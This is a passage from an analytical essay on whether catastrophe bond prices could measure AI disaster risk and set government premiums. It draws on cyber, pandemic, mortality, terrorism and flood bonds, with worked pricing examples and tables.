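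Two later events would make good tests for anyone who has the bonds' quoted prices. On 21 October the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, so for a few days investors had to consider a real possibility of a worldwide attack.

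On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. The announcement came on a Saturday, when catastrophe bond dealers are normally closed. Bloomingbit reported that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography and trades every day, fell sharply. Bitcoin's price is public and changes by the second, but it reflects only one narrow consequence of the discovery and moves for many other reasons.

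### Why the bonds might not react

Man Group argued in July that Mythos should do existing cyber bonds little harm, because the bonds cover single events and have high attachment points (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). Man Group isn't neutral, since it had told Bloomberg that it saw an opportunity in cyber bonds (*Man Group Sees Cyber Risk as 'Peak Peril' in Cat-Bond Market*, 2025), but the arithmetic supports its argument. Suppose AI tools helped criminals carry out ten separate attacks in a year, each costing Beazley $100 million. Beazley would lose $1 billion, but its PoleStar bonds would pay nothing because no single event had reached $500 million.

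The fund manager Euler ILS expected a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026 to cost cyber insurers between $100 million and $1 billion, well below the bonds' attachment points, according to Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*. Even if the loss had reached $1 billion, Beazley would have had to bear half of it for the lowest layer of its bonds to pay out.

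Man Group's argument is weaker when one flaw exposes everyone at once. If criminals had used the PHP flaws against hundreds of thousands of websites in a weekend, Beazley could reasonably have treated the claims as one event. Insurance Insider ILS's *Beazley* describes the first PoleStar bond as covering "any cyber event or series of cyber events", so how the bond defines a series could decide whether investors lose their money. The fixes came out in time, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers.

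A price might also stay the same for a more hopeful reason. Researchers used AI to find the PHP flaws, and programmers fixed them. If defenders generally get the best tools first, better hacking models could lower the chance of a billion-dollar attack, at least for companies that install updates quickly.

It is also unclear how far the price should move. Suppose that in April 2026 investors came to believe that Mythos had doubled the expected loss on PoleStar's Class A notes, from 0.82% to 1.64% a year. The notes cover losses until the end of 2028. If investors wanted the same load over expected loss as before, the price would fall by about $2 per $100 of face value. If they wanted the same multiple of expected loss, the spread would have to double to 14%, and the price would fall by about $14.

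A small revision to the expected loss might not show up in the price. If selling costs $1 per $100 and the load stays the same, the expected loss on Class A would have to rise by roughly half before an owner gained by selling. For the second PoleStar bond, which covered only the rest of 2026, it would have to more than double.

Investors could be concerned even if a cyber bond's price stayed flat. Catastrophe bond spreads generally fell during 2026, which should raise the price of older bonds with high fixed spreads. If a cyber bond's price stayed the same while comparable bonds rose in price, its buyers were demanding a higher spread relative to those bonds than before, possibly because of AI.

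Comparing cyber bonds with one another would avoid some of these problems, since money flowing into the market should affect all the bonds. If AI has mostly given ordinary criminals better tools, medium-sized attacks will become more common, and the spread on Chubb's bond should rise relative to the spreads on Beazley's. If the head of Arch is right that losses will become more systemic, Class A of the PoleStar bond should react strongly, because only a very large event can reach it. Someone with six months of marks for these two bonds could begin to test this, although Chubb and Beazley insure different customers and both bonds rarely trade.

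### Beazley's return

On 23 November, Evans (2026) reported in *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* that Beazley was seeking $200 million or more, which would end the gap in new public bonds. Beazley may simply be replacing the second PoleStar bond, which expires at the end of December. But its decision to seek a new bond suggests that it still expected an acceptable price seven months after Mythos.

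This sale offers the best chance so far to see how investors judge the risk of AI-assisted hacking, because they have to commit money at a specific spread. The obvious comparison is with the December 2025 bond. Suppose the new bond includes a layer like Class B, with an expected loss of 1.31%, and multiples on ordinary catastrophe bonds are 10% lower than a year earlier. If investors' view of cyber risk hasn't changed, the layer should pay a spread of about 8.1% instead of 9%. A spread of 9.5% would therefore suggest that investors are more worried about cyber risk, even though it is only half a point above the old spread.

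The modelled expected loss could be just as informative as the spread. If the modellers think AI has made a very large attack more likely, the estimate for losses above $500 million should rise from 2.33%, but it would also rise if Beazley had taken on more customers or raised the limits on their policies. To separate these causes, an official would need to compare the model's results for the same set of policies before and after any changes for AI. The modelling firm could run that comparison in an afternoon, and a government could ask for it without waiting for anyone to sell a bond.

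## Bonds already written on pandemics, mass death and terrorism

Beazley's cyber bonds paid nothing out in their first two years, so they show little about how a bond's price changes as a disaster unfolds. Bonds on pandemics and mass death show more, because their investors lost money from COVID-19. Investors have also bought a few bonds on terrorism, which is deliberate, like AI misuse.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

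The Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people, and international help came late. The World Bank wanted money that would reach poor countries early in the next epidemic. In June 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in two classes and added $105 million of cover through swaps, private contracts with similar terms. Donor governments paid the premiums. World Bank (2017) gives the coupons, and Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* gives the modelled risk:

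| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $225m | $95m |
| Diseases | Flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and its relatives, three other fevers |
| Coupon above LIBOR | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Spread for pandemic risk | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Chance of any loss per year | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Multiple | 1.9 | 1.5 |

LIBOR was the benchmark rate at which banks lent to one another. The spread is 0.4 points higher than the margin over LIBOR, probably because the World Bank can usually borrow for less than LIBOR.

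These multiples are very low for a new kind of bond. Beazley's first PoleStar bond paid 10.3 times its expected loss. Part of the gap arises because the PoleStar bond had a smaller expected loss. A fund that wants five percentage points above the expected loss for tying up its money would ask for a multiple of 1.6 on Class B and 5 on the PoleStar bond. Strong demand probably explains much of the rest. Investors ordered far more than the World Bank was selling, and the spread on Class B fell from an initial range of 12.25–13% to 11.5%.

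Buyers of the World Bank's pandemic bonds had little basis for estimating the risk themselves. Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum, a fund manager that bought some of the bonds, said that investors in insurance-linked securities had "never looked at how the WHO responds to pandemic outbreaks" (Alloway, 2020, *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*). The modelling firm AIR Worldwide supplied the only official estimate of the risk and, as calculation agent, also decided whether an outbreak met the trigger.

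### Six conditions and a four-month wait

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists six conditions that a coronavirus outbreak had to meet before Class B investors could lose any money. "Borrowing countries" in these conditions are those that can borrow from the World Bank, including China.

| Condition | When COVID-19 met it |
|---|---|
| At least 250 cases | By 2 February 2020 |
| At least 250 deaths in borrowing countries | By 2 February |
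| At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries | About 27 February, when Iran reported 26 |
| Twelve weeks since the outbreak began | 23 March |
| Confirmed cases above 20% of all cases | Before 31 March |
| Growing case numbers in borrowing countries | 31 March, announced on 16 April |

Class B investors lost all their principal only if more than 2,500 people died and more than eight countries besides the first had over 20 deaths each. Class A also required 2,500 deaths, and its investors could lose at most 16.67% of their principal to a coronavirus.

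The growth condition caused the last delay. AIR compared case numbers in one week with those in the next, and counted only borrowing countries. The outbreak in China was shrinking, which offset some of the growth elsewhere. In its first report, on 9 April, AIR found that growth was not positive, so nobody was paid. AIR found positive growth in its second report, which covered 31 March to 13 April.

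Investors lost $132.5 million on the bonds, and the swaps brought the payout to $195.84 million. On 27 April, a committee divided the money among 64 countries, almost four months after China reported the outbreak.

Critics had expected this. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, calculated that the terms ruled out any payout in the first 14 weeks. It cited a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that the monthly cost of responding to Ebola in 2014 rose from $5 million to $490 million within about four months. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Alloway that the triggers had to be late and complex to make a payout less likely. The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world total, when the outbreak met the last condition. That is a fair defence of the timing, although countries with few tests would have missed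 many cases.

The payout exceeded the $107.2 million that the donors had paid in premiums, but they could not have counted on this. If the swaps were as risky as the bonds, AIR's figures imply an average payout of about $21 million a year, compared with the roughly $36 million a year that the donors paid. The payout also doesn't prove that AIR underestimated the risk, because a 9.44% yearly chance of a loss on Class B means a 26% chance of at least one loss in three years.

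### What the price added to the case counts

The price of the Class B bonds had already been a false alarm during the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. By June 2019 the outbreak had killed enough people for investors to lose 60% of their principal if the disease also met the conditions on spread and growth. At some point that year the price fell as low as 40 cents on the dollar, according to Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Signal Coronavirus Nearing Pandemic Status* (2020). The price was that low either because investors were almost certain of the 60% loss or because hardly anyone wanted to buy. Ebola killed almost 2,300 people in Congo but only a few in neighbouring Uganda, and the bonds never paid out for the outbreak.

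No exchange listed the bonds, so most of the 2020 prices on record are quotes that dealers gave investors. The quotes below come from Claims Journal, two reports in Insurance Journal and three from Artemis: *No coronavirus price response from World Bank’s pandemic cat bond yet*, *Pandemic cat bond secondary price reacts as coronavirus cases rise* and *Pandemic cat bond price plummets on growing coronavirus threat*.

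| Date in 2020 | Class B, cents on the dollar | Class A | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | About 70 | No change | 305 |
| 17 February | 45 on average, near 70 at some dealers | – | 1,669 |
| 27 February | 60 to 70 | Just under 100 | About 2,800 |
| 2 March | As low as 5 | As low as 75 to 80 | About 3,000 |
| 11 March | Under 10 at some dealers | About 85 | Over 4,000 |
| 16 April | Just above 10 | About 85 | Almost 150,000 |

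The price was slow to react. On 3 February Class B was still quoted at about 70, a price that reflected Ebola, although China had locked down Wuhan 11 days earlier. By the time the average quote fell two weeks later, reported deaths had risen more than fivefold. Dealers' quotes also varied widely. If investors expected to lose either everything or nothing, a quote of 45 implied roughly a 55% chance of a total loss and a quote of 70 implied 30%. Strohecker (2020), in *World Bank pandemic bond under pressure as coronavirus spreads*, found a similar gap two days later, with one broker quoting 45 cents and another 62.5, and described the bonds as largely illiquid.

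In late February, investors were still quoting Class B at a price above its low during the Ebola outbreak. Someone comparing the two prices would have thought that Ebola in 2019 had been the greater threat. That was wrong about what the bonds would pay, and much further off about the danger to the public.

By early March the price of Class B had little further to fall. It stayed at around 10 over the next five weeks, while reported deaths rose from about 4,000 to almost 150,000. Investors can't lose more than their principal, so the price couldn't be much lower for the worst epidemic in a century than for a bad one. Similarly, the price of an AI bond that pays in full at $5 billion of losses couldn't reflect how far losses might exceed that amount.

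Some dealers were offering only 75 to 80 cents on the dollar for Class A, even though a coronavirus could cost its holders at most 16.67% of their principal, which would leave them with about 83 cents plus interest in July. The dealers may have had reasons unrelated to the virus, such as needing cash, misreading the terms or wanting a large margin for holding something they might not be able to sell.

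The best evidence for the price as a measure of risk comes from April. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the price of Class B hardly moved after AIR's ruling of 9 April, even though the ruling might have suggested that investors would avoid a loss. At about 10% of face value, the price implied roughly a 90% chance of a total loss before the bonds matured in July. AIR confirmed that loss a week later. An analyst at the rating agency DBRS Morningstar had publicly suggested that growth might turn positive in late May, so investors seem to have been more confident of a loss than the analyst was.

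Even then, they were forecasting the result of a formula based on public case counts. That forecast is useful to someone who wants to know whether the bond will pay, but there is no sign that the price contained information about the virus that health officials lacked.

The World Bank had planned to market a second series around May 2020 but never issued one. Alloway notes that the pandemic hurt investors' other holdings at the same time as their bonds, so investors would probably have wanted a higher coupon. Schmelzer said Plenum would probably have bought a new series if it had excluded COVID-19.

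### Bonds on mass death

Life insurers lose money when many more people die than usual. In December 2003 Swiss Re, which reinsures them, sponsored a $400 million bond called Vita Capital to cover this risk. Artemis' *Vita Capital Ltd* explains that it used official death rates from five countries, each with a fixed weight:

index = 100 × weighted death rate this year ÷ weighted death rate in 2002

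Investors began to lose principal if the index passed 130 in any calendar year. The United States had about 2.4 million deaths in 2002, so a 30% rise there would have meant more than 700,000 extra deaths in one year. The index counted deaths from any cause, so nobody had to prove that a particular virus or attack was responsible.

Later Vita bonds also weighted deaths by age and sex, and these weights can strongly affect the index. Suppose a pandemic raises deaths by 15% among old people and 5% among everyone else. If old people account for 80% of normal deaths, total deaths rise by 13%. An index that gives old people a weight of only 20% rises by 7%.

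Investors accepted modest spreads on these bonds. Insurance Journal (2008) reports that Munich Re paid 1.35% above LIBOR on a $100 million bond. According to InvestmentNews, early bonds without a guarantee from a bond insurer paid at least 1.25%, while those with one paid 0.2% to 0.3%. The guarantee didn't change the chance of a pandemic, so the spread on a guaranteed bond mainly reflected the risk that the guarantor wouldn't pay.

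Swiss Re's 2015 bond had a modelled expected loss of 0.99% and paid 2.9%, about 2.9 times that. Its 2021 bond had an expected loss of 0.75% and paid 3%, four times that, according to Artemis' *Vita Capital VI Limited (Series 2021-1)*. Buyers therefore wanted a higher return for each point of expected loss during the pandemic, even though the new bond excluded COVID-19 deaths during 2021.

Vita Capital VI, a $100 million mortality bond from 2015, covered Britain, Canada and Australia until the end of 2020. The rating agency S&P warned in April 2020 that it might downgrade the bond, then withdrew the warning as deaths fell. Artemis' *S&P takes Vita Capital VI mortality bond off negative watch* explains that most of the people who died were old, and that the bond's index gave their deaths little weight. The bond has since matured.

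The $120 million bond from 2021 also covered the United States, and investors lost all of it. By March 2024 the index had passed the attachment point in the United States, Britain and Canada, according to Artemis' *Swiss Re likely to make ~$151m recovery from mortality cat bonds*. Investors in another Swiss Re bond, which covered mortality and storms, lost about $33 million of their $80 million. These investors lost more than buyers of the World Bank's bonds did, and their losses came after the emergency seemed to be over.

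The price of the 2021 bond reacted more slowly than the pandemic bonds' prices had. A price that depends on official statistics can lag far behind the deaths. In May 2023, quotes implied a loss of up to half, based on preliminary figures for deaths in 2022. Bids were still around 40 cents on the dollar in mid-November 2023 but fell below three cents by the end of December.

Investors learn more from a payout than from a few years without one. Suppose an investor in early 2021 thought the yearly chance of a loss was equally likely to be 1% or 5%. After a loss within three years, they should put the probability of the 5% figure at about 83%. But by then Swiss Re had little need for a new price. Artemis' *Swiss Re redeems Matterhorn mortality cat bond early* reported in early 2026 that no mortality catastrophe bonds remained outstanding, most likely because ordinary reinsurance for this risk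 was cheap and plentiful.

### The World Cup and Baltic PCC

The first terrorism bond covered the 2006 football World Cup. FIFA, which runs the tournament, receives much of its television and sponsorship money beforehand and would have to return it if the games didn't take place. Euromoney's *CSFB scores first with world cup bond* recounts that the insurer AXA cancelled its cover for the 2002 tournament after the attacks of 11 September 2001. FIFA found a replacement at a higher price. For 2006 it turned to investors, who bought a bond of about $260 million called Golden Goal Finance.

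The bond's trigger was narrow. According to Artemis' *Golden Goal Finance Ltd*, the final counted as cancelled only if it had produced no official result and could not take place by 31 August 2007. The final was due in July 2006, so FIFA had more than a year to reschedule it. Investors would have lost nothing if an attack had killed hundreds of people at an earlier match but the final had gone ahead. A natural disaster could also have triggered the bond.

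Canadian Underwriter reports that FIFA paid less for the bond than the cheapest insurance would have cost. The price reflected the risk that one football match would be cancelled for any insured reason, and the risk of attacks elsewhere in Germany did not directly affect it. The investors, who got their money back, had to trust that FIFA wanted the tournament to happen, because FIFA alone decided whether to cancel.

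The next big step took 16 years. Pool Re, a reinsurer with British government backing, covers insurers in Great Britain against terrorism. In 2019 it sponsored what Intelligent Insurer's *Pool Re places first catastrophe bond for terrorism risk* describes as the first to cover terrorism alone. It has since sponsored three more through the same company, Baltic PCC:

| Year | Size | Spread |
|---|---|---|
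| 2019 | £75m | 5.9% |
| 2022 | £100m | 5.5% |
| 2025 | £100m | 5.9% |
| 2026 | £100m | – |

The first bond covered losses above £500 million in a year, after Pool Re's members had paid their own share. It covered physical damage, including damage from chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, according to Counter Terror Business' *Pool Re issues £75 million terrorism reinsurance bond*. A shooting that killed many people but damaged little property would not have triggered it.

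The spread barely changed between 2019 and 2025. Investors may have thought the danger had stayed the same, but a flat spread would also be likely if most of it compensated them for tying up their capital. If a fund wanted five percentage points for that, only 0.9 points of a 5.9% spread would cover the expected loss. A rise of half in the expected loss would then add less than half a point to the spread, about as much as the spread moved between one sale and the next.

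Investors have bought at least five terrorism bonds since the World Cup deal, including AXA XL's 2026 bond on US terrorism. Artemis' *Pool Re secures £100m of terrorism retro* puts Pool Re's wider reinsurance programme at £2.75 billion in 2026, so even this regular sponsor gets most of its protection from outside the bond market.

### Attackers who adapt and governments that pay

Modellers can estimate the damage from a terrorist attack much better than the frequency of attacks. For the first Baltic bond, Pool Re used its own model, which Cranfield University calibrated with computational fluid dynamics, a method that can simulate how a blast travels between buildings. Such a simulation can estimate the damage a bomb of a given size would do to a London street, but not how many people will try to plant one next year.

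Past attacks are a poor guide to that number because attackers, unlike hurricanes, respond to defences. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of attacking each of ten stations this year, and the police then protect five of them completely. If the attackers can't see the guards, the total chance of an attack falls from 10% to 5%. If they can, they might choose only among the other five stations, which would double the chance at each to 2% and leave the total at 10%.

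Much of the evidence about attackers' plans is also secret. Criminals who use AI to attack a power grid would raise the same difficulties. They could also switch to another model if one developer improved its safeguards, which would make that developer's bond safer without reducing the danger to the grid.

Government guarantees have also reduced the demand for terrorism bonds. After 2001 the US Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), under which the government pays part of insurers' losses from a large attack. Insurers pay nothing in advance, whereas $100 million of cover from a bond at Pool Re's spread would cost $5.9 million a year. PropertyCasualty360's *Terror Bonds Prove Their Worth at World Cup* (2006) reported that the modelling firm RMS expected more terrorism bonds because TRIA might end after 2007. Congress extended the law, and no wave of bonds followed. The lack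 of a trusted estimate of how often attacks happen may also have discouraged sponsors and investors.

A public guarantee can occasionally give an institution a reason to sponsor a bond. Pool Re (2025) describes its bonds as part of its mission to protect British taxpayers from the cost of terrorism. A government that guaranteed AI losses could likewise sponsor a bond to share them with investors.

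### Small markets that rely on one model

None of these risks has produced a large or steady market. The World Bank sold its pandemic bonds once. Swiss Re sold mortality bonds repeatedly, including the eighth in its Vita series in 2021, but that market had shrunk to nothing by early 2026. Pool Re is the only sponsor that has sold terrorism bonds regularly. Its two latest, if both are still in force, make up roughly 0.4% of all outstanding catastrophe bonds.

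Investors also had few independent estimates to compare. AIR both modelled the pandemic bonds and decided whether their trigger had been met, and Pool Re supplied the model for its first bond even though it was buying the protection. Estimates for mortality bonds had the firmest basis. Milliman's *Taming the Cat* describes how the consulting firm used historical data to simulate hundreds of thousands of possible futures. Even so, investors in the 2021 bond lost everything, although its modelled expected loss was only 0.75% a year.

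An AI bond would probably begin with one sponsor, one risk model and few trades. Like the pandemic bonds, it might lose value just as shares fell, and like the terrorism bonds, it would cover harm caused by people who adapt to defences. The pandemic and mortality bonds were workable partly because the WHO already counted cases and national statistics offices already counted deaths for other reasons, but no comparable body keeps an agreed count of the harm that AI systems cause.

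## Using bond prices to set a government's premium

A government that insured AI disasters would have to set a premium, even without an agreed count of the harm AI causes. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, and Trout and colleagues both look to the layered coverage for US nuclear accidents. Ordinary insurers pay the first $500 million or so, the nuclear operators' shared liability covers the next layer, and the government covers losses above that. According to Trout, the government set the operators' fees by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so a careless plant paid as much as a careful one of the same size.

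A bond price might allow a fee that follows the risk more closely. Suppose the US government agrees to pay for losses between $10 billion and $1 trillion from any AI disaster, and developers and private insurers bear everything below $10 billion. An official wants to charge developers the expected yearly cost. The only market price available is for a bond that pays in full if an AI disaster causes more than $1 billion in losses. The official would take these steps:

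1. Observe the bond's spread, say 6% a year.
2. Remove the load. If investors want six times the expected loss, the expected loss is 1%.
3. Turn this into a probability. The bond pays all or nothing, so the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion is 1%.
4. Use that chance to estimate the yearly cost of losses between $10 billion and $1 trillion.
5. Divide the cost among the developers.

The official could easily misjudge the load by a factor of three. Extrapolating to larger losses adds a much bigger error.

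### A hundredfold range from one price

Nobody has seen an AI disaster of this size, so the official has to assume how quickly the chance of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. A common assumption for disasters is a power law, under which a loss ten times as large is always less likely by the same factor. If x is the loss in billions of dollars, then

yearly chance of a loss above x = 1% × x^(−α)

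With an exponent α of 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. To find the cost of the government's layer, divide it into thin slices. Each slice costs its thickness multiplied by the chance that losses reach it. Adding up the slices gives

expected yearly cost = 1% × (1000^(1−α) − 10^(1−α)) / (1−α) billion dollars

(When α is exactly 1, the cost is 1% × ln(1000/10).) Three plausible exponents give very different bills:

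| Exponent | Chance of a loss above $10bn | Chance of a loss above $100bn | Expected yearly cost of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32% | 0.1% | $569m |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | $46m |
| 1.5 | 0.032% | 0.001% | $5.7m |

All three rows assume the same 1% chance of a loss above $1 billion. The bond measures only that chance, so even a perfect bond price would not narrow this hundredfold range. An official who thought the three exponents equally likely might charge the average, $207 million a year, more than 90% of which comes from the top row.

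With an exponent of 0.5, about three-quarters of the cost comes from the part of the layer above $100 billion. Losses that large might hurt investors' other holdings, which would distort the price of any bond that covered them. The power law could also fail. A $1 billion disaster might be caused by a faulty model update and a $1 trillion disaster by an engineered pathogen, and there is no obvious reason the frequency of one would predict the frequency of the other.

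A second bond that paid out for losses above $10 billion would help identify the exponent, because an accurate price would show whether the chance of a payout was 0.32%, 0.1% or 0.032%. But if the official could establish only that the chance was between 0.05% and 0.2%, the layer might still cost anything from $12 million to $199 million a year. Even that range would be hard to establish, because a fund that wants five percentage points above its expected loss would ask for 5.05% at one end and 5.2% at the other.

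### Selling a slice of the government's own risk

The FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, once studied a way to avoid extrapolating. For almost 60 years after its creation in 1933, it had to charge every bank the same rate, so safe banks subsidised risky ones. A 1991 law required it to charge according to risk and let it buy private reinsurance for up to 10% of its loss on any bank. In the method described in the FDIC's *Private Reinsurance Feasibility Study* (1993), a reinsurer would pay a tenth of whatever the FDIC lost if a bank failed, and the FDIC would multiply the reinsurer's price by ten to get the bank's premium.

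The AI equivalent might be a $990 million bond that pays 0.1% of all losses in the government's layer. With an exponent of 1, investors would expect to lose about $46,000 a year, or 0.005% of their principal. If they also wanted five percentage points a year for tying up their money, the bond would cost about $50 million a year, which is more than the expected annual cost of the whole layer. Since the bond covers only a thousandth of the layer, charging developers at the same rate for all of it would cost them about $50 billion a year. The government can charge far less because it doesn't have to set aside $990 billion in advance.

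A government couldn't infer the exponent from the price either. The spread would be about 5.06% at an exponent of 0.5 and 5.005% at an exponent of 1, and ordinary changes in the bond market would hide the difference.

The FDIC expected other distortions. Reinsurers might insist on a cap on their losses or an easy way to cancel, which would make their price too low for a government that had promised to pay in full for years. They might also charge extra in case the FDIC sold a failed bank's assets badly. The FDIC thought the prices could still help it rank banks and charge less to those that reinsurers considered safer. Few reinsurers were interested on terms the FDIC could accept.

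An AI regulator could use bond prices in the same way to divide its bill among developers. In the earlier example, two developers' matching bonds paid spreads of 12% and 8%. The first developer was either 1.5 or three times as risky as the second, depending on how investors set the load, so it should pay either 60% ($27.6 million) or 75% ($34.5 million) of a $46 million bill. This assumes that a developer twice as likely as its rival to cause a $1 billion loss is also twice as likely to cause a $100 billion one.

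Even if the government knew the right premium, Congress might not let the government charge it. Soon after the FDIC began charging banks by risk, Congress barred it from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks once its fund had reached a certain level. A later FDIC study found that more than 95% of insured banks paid nothing for almost ten years. After several years without a disaster, AI developers could ask for the same exemption.

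### When investors expect the regulator to act

Besides using a bond's price to set a fee, a regulator might halt the developer's newest model if the bond's spread rose sharply. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows how such a policy can make the price less informative. In one example, a company's board replaces bad chief executives. A middling share price could mean that the chief executive is mediocre and will stay, or that the chief executive is terrible and will soon be replaced.

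Suppose investors know the yearly chance that a developer's systems will trigger its bond, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants to halt the newest model if that chance is above 3%, and a halt would lower it by two percentage points. For simplicity, investors want no load, so the spread roughly equals the chance they expect after any halt.

| Chance if the model stays in use | What an informed regulator would do | Spread |
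|---|---|---|
| 2% | Leave it alone | 2% |
| 4% | Halt the model | 2% |
| 6% | Halt the model | 4% |

Any spread between 1% and 3% could mean that the developer is fairly safe, or that it is dangerous and investors expect a halt. If the regulator ignores a 2% spread, investors who know the chance is 4% will ask for 4%. The regulator will then see the danger and halt the model, so investors should have asked for only 2%. Bond and colleagues prove that no stable price exists if the regulator has no information of its own. They interpret this as a breakdown in trading, with dealers refusing to quote prices that would lose them money.

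A regulator with its own evidence can do better. In the model, it can follow its preferred policy if the largest error in its estimate is less than half the improvement its action would bring. Here a halt lowers the chance by two points, so the estimate must be off by less than one point, which is accurate enough to tell 2% from 4%. If the error is only slightly below that limit, the regulator may still misinterpret the market price. A bond would therefore be most informative to a regulator that already has good audits, and could provide almost no information as a substitute for them.

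As remedies, Bond and colleagues suggest that the authority could publish what it knows, watch several securities at once, or create a contract that pays out if it acts. If a contract that paid $1 on a halt traded at 90 cents, a 2% spread on the bond would imply that the underlying chance was close to 4%. The developer's shares might also help, because a halt protects bondholders but hurts shareholders. A low spread and a sudden fall in the shares would together suggest that investors expected a halt. The authority could share what it knows by giving bond investors summary scores from classified tests of frontier models, which Trout and colleagues suggest that governments give to insurers.

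The feedback should be weaker if the regulator uses the price only to set a fee. A fee that rose gradually with the spread might make a developer somewhat more careful, but more dangerous developers would probably still have higher spreads. The example is ambiguous because a sudden, effective action makes a dangerous developer look like a safe one.

A government that acts on bond prices can also discourage traders from researching the risks. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know if the government learns from the price. Suppose a fund discovers a danger and bets against the developer's bond. If its trade alerts the regulator and the regulator halts the model, the bond recovers and the fund loses its profit.

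*Market Based Mechanisms* (2021) warns that people may manipulate a price if policy depends on it. Suppose five developers share the $46 million bill equally, and the bill rises and falls in proportion to the spread. If the spread fell from 6% to 5%, each developer would save about $1.5 million a year. One developer could try to lower the spread by having a friendly fund buy $50 million of a two-year bond at $2 per $100 above its fair price. The fund would overpay by $1 million, and the developer would save about $3 million over the two years. Basing the bill on average prices over a long period would make manipulation more expensive.

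### Bank debt as an early warning

Since the 1980s, bank regulators have considered a similar idea using subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after it has paid depositors and most other creditors. Holders of this debt lose money if the bank fails and gain little if a risky bet succeeds, so they have much the same concerns as a deposit insurer. *Analysis of Proposals for a Minimum Subordinated Debt Requirement* (Lang and Robertson, 2000) describes two ways the debt could restrain a bank. Investors could demand a higher yield from a riskier bank, and supervisors could treat the rising yield as a warning. Some proposals would have required large banks to sell such debt regularly, so that supervisors always had a recent price.

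In 1988 the economists Robert Avery, Terrence Belton and Michael Goldberg found little connection between the yields on large US banking companies' subordinated debt in 1983 and 1984 and measures of the companies' risk. A 1996 paper by Mark Flannery and Sorin Sorescu covered a longer period, 1983 to 1991, and found that yields did come to reflect differences between banks in the later years, once investors were less sure of a government rescue. The results are compatible, since investors have no reason to study a bank's risk if they expect taxpayers to bear the loss. Investors in an AI bond would have less reason to expect a rescue, because the bond is designed to make them bear losses from a disaster.

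Officials were divided on whether to make the debt compulsory. In the Federal Reserve's summary, *Using Subordinated Debt as an Instrument of Market Discipline* (1999), by a Federal Reserve study group, concluded that a well-designed rule was feasible and would probably add significant market discipline. According to the U.S. Treasury, its joint report with the Federal Reserve Board in December 2000 found that the evidence supported using subordinated debt in this way, but that the net benefits of a mandate were not clear enough to justify one.

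Bank supervisors didn't need to require banks to issue subordinated debt, because nearly all the largest banks already sold it and the agencies were already watching the yields. No developer has sold an AI bond, so to get a price, AI regulators would have to sponsor bonds themselves or require developers to do so.

Bond and colleagues cite evidence that prices of bank securities contain information supervisors lack, and that US supervisors make substantial use of this information. But spreads on large banks' debt were still low in early 2007, shortly before the worst banking crisis since the 1930s. Thousands of investors studied those banks, which published accounts every quarter, whereas an AI bond would have fewer investors and worse data.

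### FEMA's flood bonds

The US government has sponsored catastrophe bonds for a public insurance programme, the National Flood Insurance Program. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the programme, bought cover from bond investors every year from 2018 to 2024. The bonds, called FloodSmart Re, covered a share of the programme's losses from a named storm. The seventh and latest provided $575 million (FEMA, 2024). According to FEMA's *National Flood Insurance Program's Reinsurance Program*, it covered 10% of losses between $8 billion and $9 billion and 23.75% of losses between $9 billion and $11 billion.

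In 2019 FEMA paid $32 million for the first year of $300 million in cover, or 10.7%. In 2023 it paid $50.4 million for $275 million, or 18.3%, even though losses had to reach $7 billion instead of $6 billion before the cover began to pay. An official who divided both prices by the same multiple would have concluded that the risk in FEMA's layer had risen by about 70%. Higher risk may explain some of the price increase, but multiples were also exceptionally high throughout the catastrophe bond market in 2023.

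FEMA estimates how often floods will happen without using bond prices. *Risk Rating 2.0 Methodology and Data Sources* (2021) explains that expected losses for most policies come from three commercial flood models, with adjustments based partly on past claims. FEMA's consultants then divided the price of each layer of reinsurance by its modelled loss and fitted a curve to the results. They used the curve to estimate a suitable charge for the layers that FEMA keeps, and added a load to policyholders' premiums. FEMA counts its bonds as reinsurance, so their prices probably affect the load.

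FEMA also says that its bonds up to early 2022 did not raise policyholders' rates. Both statements can be true, because the load pays for risk that FEMA keeps as well as risk that it passes on. In effect, FEMA takes the probability from models and the load from the market. It would be much harder for an official to set a premium using an AI bond's price, because they would have to assume the load and infer the probability from the price.

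The bonds also depended on politics. Artemis' *FEMA said to have halted work on FloodSmart Re 2025-1 catastrophe bond* (2025) reports that FEMA stopped preparing its next bond, a decision that sources attributed to the Trump administration's scrutiny of spending. FEMA did buy ordinary reinsurance for 2025, but Reinsurance News reports that it seems to have stopped buying that afterwards too. If flood premiums had depended on a yearly bond sale, FEMA would have lost the price it used to set them, even though the risk of floods had not fallen.

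Some of the older bonds still have prices, but these don't measure the risk of next year's floods. According to Artemis' *FloodSmart Re cat bonds extended further*, in March 2026 FEMA still put its losses from 2024's Hurricane Helene at just over $7 billion. That was close to the attachment points of several notes, which traders quoted at between 20 and 75 cents on the dollar. FEMA had extended some of them to 2030 while it finished counting claims, so their prices mainly reflected Helene's likely final cost.

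### Asking experts instead

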